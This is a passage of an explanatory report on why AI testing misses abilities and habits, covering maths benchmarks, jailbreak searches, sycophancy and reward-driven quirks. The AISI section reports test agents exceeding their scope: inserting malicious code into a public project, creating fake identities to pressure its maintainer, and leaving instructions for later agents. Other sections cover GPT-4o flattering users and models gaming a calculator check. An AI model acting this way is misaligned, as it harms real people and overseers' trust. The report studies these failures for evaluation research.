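The system also had to identify which of its attempts were correct. On the public tasks, at least one attempt was right for 86% of the test grids, but the final guesses were right for only 77%. For one grid, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers and only one attempt was right. A majority vote would have discarded the correct answer, but the judges kept it.

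Land developed the main ideas on older models in autumn 2025, then assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 in December. A developer could in principle have tried something similar before release. The paper has not been peer reviewed, though ARC Prize ran the official test itself.

### Open mathematics problems

Unsolved mathematics problems make a good test of hidden ability, because nobody could have taught the model the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 such problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so false successes should be extremely rare.

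Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up, and it solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
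| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The problems Astra solved in the official run were ones it could solve every time. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, and none of the four successful attempts could have finished within the official test's limit, though repeating that test might have found a cheaper solution. Those three problems needed longer attempts, and two of them also needed some luck, because two in three attempts at them failed.

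One of the extra solutions came from the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the unsuccessful attempts therefore ran until they had cost between $545 and $572, instead of stopping at $300. Another attempt in the same run disproved problem 1 at a cost of $405. The researchers left this solution out of the score because it had gone over budget. The planned test would have missed this ability because it would have stopped the attempt at $300.

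Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, Epoch ran it on 56 between two and five times each, for 172 attempts in total. These failures are weak evidence about any single problem, because if Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving it, three attempts would still all fail about 30% of the time. The whole exercise cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so even an organisation that wants the answer can't keep repeating attempts for long.

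By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes work by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show that Astra could have solved 17 with enough attempts.

Other claims concern models that people could already use. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, which it had found with Astra before releasing it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude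 Fable have since proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces.

If Fedasiuk is right, no new scaffold or extensive search was needed, and someone only had to ask the question. But Astra's result was already public, so a chatbot with web access could have read about it. A user who knows that a proof exists also has a reason to keep trying.

### Jailbreaks

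Organised searches for jailbreaks have taken from minutes to thousands of hours. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one.

Anthropic has tested one set of defences with both an invited group and the public. The invited group of 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company put a revised version, which refused fewer harmless requests, on a public website for a week. There, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Because the defences had changed, the results don't show that the public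 searches better than a chosen team. However, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak did not mean that the next few thousand would also pass without one.

All these hours measure how well refusals and filters hold up. They don't measure the model's knowledge, which a developer can check with a helpful-only version.

### Agents that attacked real people during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says some agents instead targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

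AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

At a rate of 10 in 122, or about 8%, a tester would need only about 35 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing such an action. For Mythos 5 alone, 13 runs would be enough. A lack of samples therefore can't explain why this behaviour came as a surprise.

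AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, with open internet access and without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat it as impossible within the permitted scope. That mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, less capable models and had not reconsidered it soon enough. Testing had not covered this combination of model, task and tools.

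The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so the 8% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would do this on its own. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

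Earlier agents may also have done something like this without anyone noticing. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI discovered the attack because a general security monitor flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar cases.

Once someone has found dangerous conditions, developers can recreate them in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company built an evaluation modelled on a similar incident, in which its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

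### Habits that users noticed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why testing had not stopped the update.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of real users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The conditions were therefore realistic, and flattery was not rare. But the comparison relied on signs of approval such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like being flattered. The standard tests also looked good, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway,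 a decision it later called wrong.

Another habit, stranger and less harmful, was a growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. The company started looking for verbal tics, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

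By the time of GPT-5.4, the habit had grown. An optional personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

OpenAI designed the Nerdy personality and could easily have tested it. Testing only the default personality would have missed most of the goblin mentions, which looks like poor input coverage. However, mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. A count of unusual words before and after training would probably have revealed the change.

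No single answer could have revealed the habit, however, because the problem was how often the model mentioned goblins. One mention is harmless and may even be charming, so a judge who reads answers one at a time has nothing to flag. A tester looking for one clear example, as in a capability test, would never find one.

### How a discovery changes the frequency

People can start using a technique as soon as somebody publishes it. Suppose a jailbreak prompt works 90% of the time, and one request in 10 million contains it. In a billion requests, the model will give about 90 harmful answers. If the prompt becomes popular and one request in 10,000 contains it, the number rises to 90,000. The prompt's share of real use, w(x), has grown, while the model and the prompt's elicitation probability, p(x), have stayed the same. Any rate that the developer measured earlier is now 1,000 times too low.

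The same applies to useful techniques. Anyone could copy Kojima and colleagues' phrase into a prompt. Land's scaffold takes more effort and money to run, but he has released all its code.

A spontaneous behaviour recurs whether or not anybody looks for it. Publicity doesn't usually make it more common, and may prompt the developer to fix it.

A spontaneous behaviour sometimes spreads the way a technique does. In AISI's test, an agent wrote down instructions that let later agents continue its work. Mentions of goblins spread differently. OpenAI found many of them in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and thinks earlier models' answers helped carry the habit into later training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did after that setting was removed.

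### A test team compared with the public

In a post for Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer proposes using a team of 100 contractors as a stand-in for attackers. Such a team could well outdo any lone terrorist, but probably not the machine learning research community as a whole.

For illustration, suppose a dangerous technique takes an average of 100,000 hours of searching to find, and every hour has the same chance of success. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours has about a 1% chance of finding it. The 100 contractors, working 160 hours each, have about a 15% chance. If a million people spend one hour each, at least one of them will almost certainly find it.

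The contractors are still far ahead of the attacker, but only until someone publishes the technique and the attacker can use it without searching. But the contractors can read the same publication, and Clymer's reply relies on this. He suggests treating a long deployment as a series of shorter periods in which the model, its surroundings and the known techniques stay roughly fixed. At the start of each period, the team repeats its tests with whatever the research community has published, so it doesn't have to predict the community's discoveries as long as it keeps up with them.

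Retesting can work only if the developer reacts faster than the attackers do. It also can't cover a technique that its inventor keeps secret, unless the developer notices it in use. If retesting reveals a danger, a developer who runs the model on its own servers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions within days of the sycophantic update, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version for everyone.

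None of this works once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy and fine-tune it. Redwood Research warns that better scaffolds and training methods could make such models much more dangerous over time. Retesting would still reveal the danger and could help others prepare.

A developer who plans to release weights therefore has to judge in advance what the whole research community might achieve with them over several years. Clymer suggests forecasting improvements as well as monitoring them. For released weights, the developer has to rely mostly on the forecast, and the cases from 2022 onwards give little reason to think that anyone can predict which phrase or scaffold will matter.

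### Causes of the known cases

The table covers discoveries made during testing as well as after release, because the tests often give better evidence about the cause.

| Case | Where it came to light | Could more samples alone have found it? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Research on a released model | Perhaps, in part | A phrase in the prompt |
| Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Two tests on the same day | Not tested | A harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
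| Land's scaffold for ARC-AGI-2 | Research on released models | Probably in part | Other input formats, more attempts and a way to choose among them |
| Astra's three extra Erdős problems | Further attempts before release | Unlikely within $300 per attempt | A larger budget for each attempt, and some luck |
| Proof about nonsofic groups | Reported use of released models | Unknown | The question, or the news that it had an answer |
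| Jailbreaks | Organised and public searches | Sometimes | A prompt that gets past the refusals |
| Attacks on real people | AISI's cyber test | Not under ordinary conditions | The combination of a capable model, a hard task and open internet access |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Public use | No | A test that measured it |
| Goblins | Public use | No | A count of the word |
| GPT-5.4's higher rate of calculator hacking, a habit first seen in GPT-5.1 | Comparison with real use | No | Test software that matched the real system |

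Missing conditions appear more often in the table than a shortage of samples, but they may not be the more common problem, because testers who repeat their prompts before release will already have found many of the abilities that repetition can reveal. Suppose a model has 100 abilities worth finding, 90 of which need only more attempts and ten of which need a new technique. If testing finds 80 of the 90 and none of the ten, ten of each kind remain. If users then find five of the first kind and eight of the second, 62% of the discoveries after release will have needed a new technique, even though only 10% of the original 100 abilities did.

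Publicity also distorts the picture. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI and mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI announced ten solutions, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, and it has not disclosed how many. Epoch avoids this distortion by counting every failure on its fixed list. No similar list exists for habits, and people are more likely to notice and report goblins than an equally large increase in some ordinary word. The cases can show that each of these causes occurs, but not how often, and they leave out every ability and habit that nobody has found.
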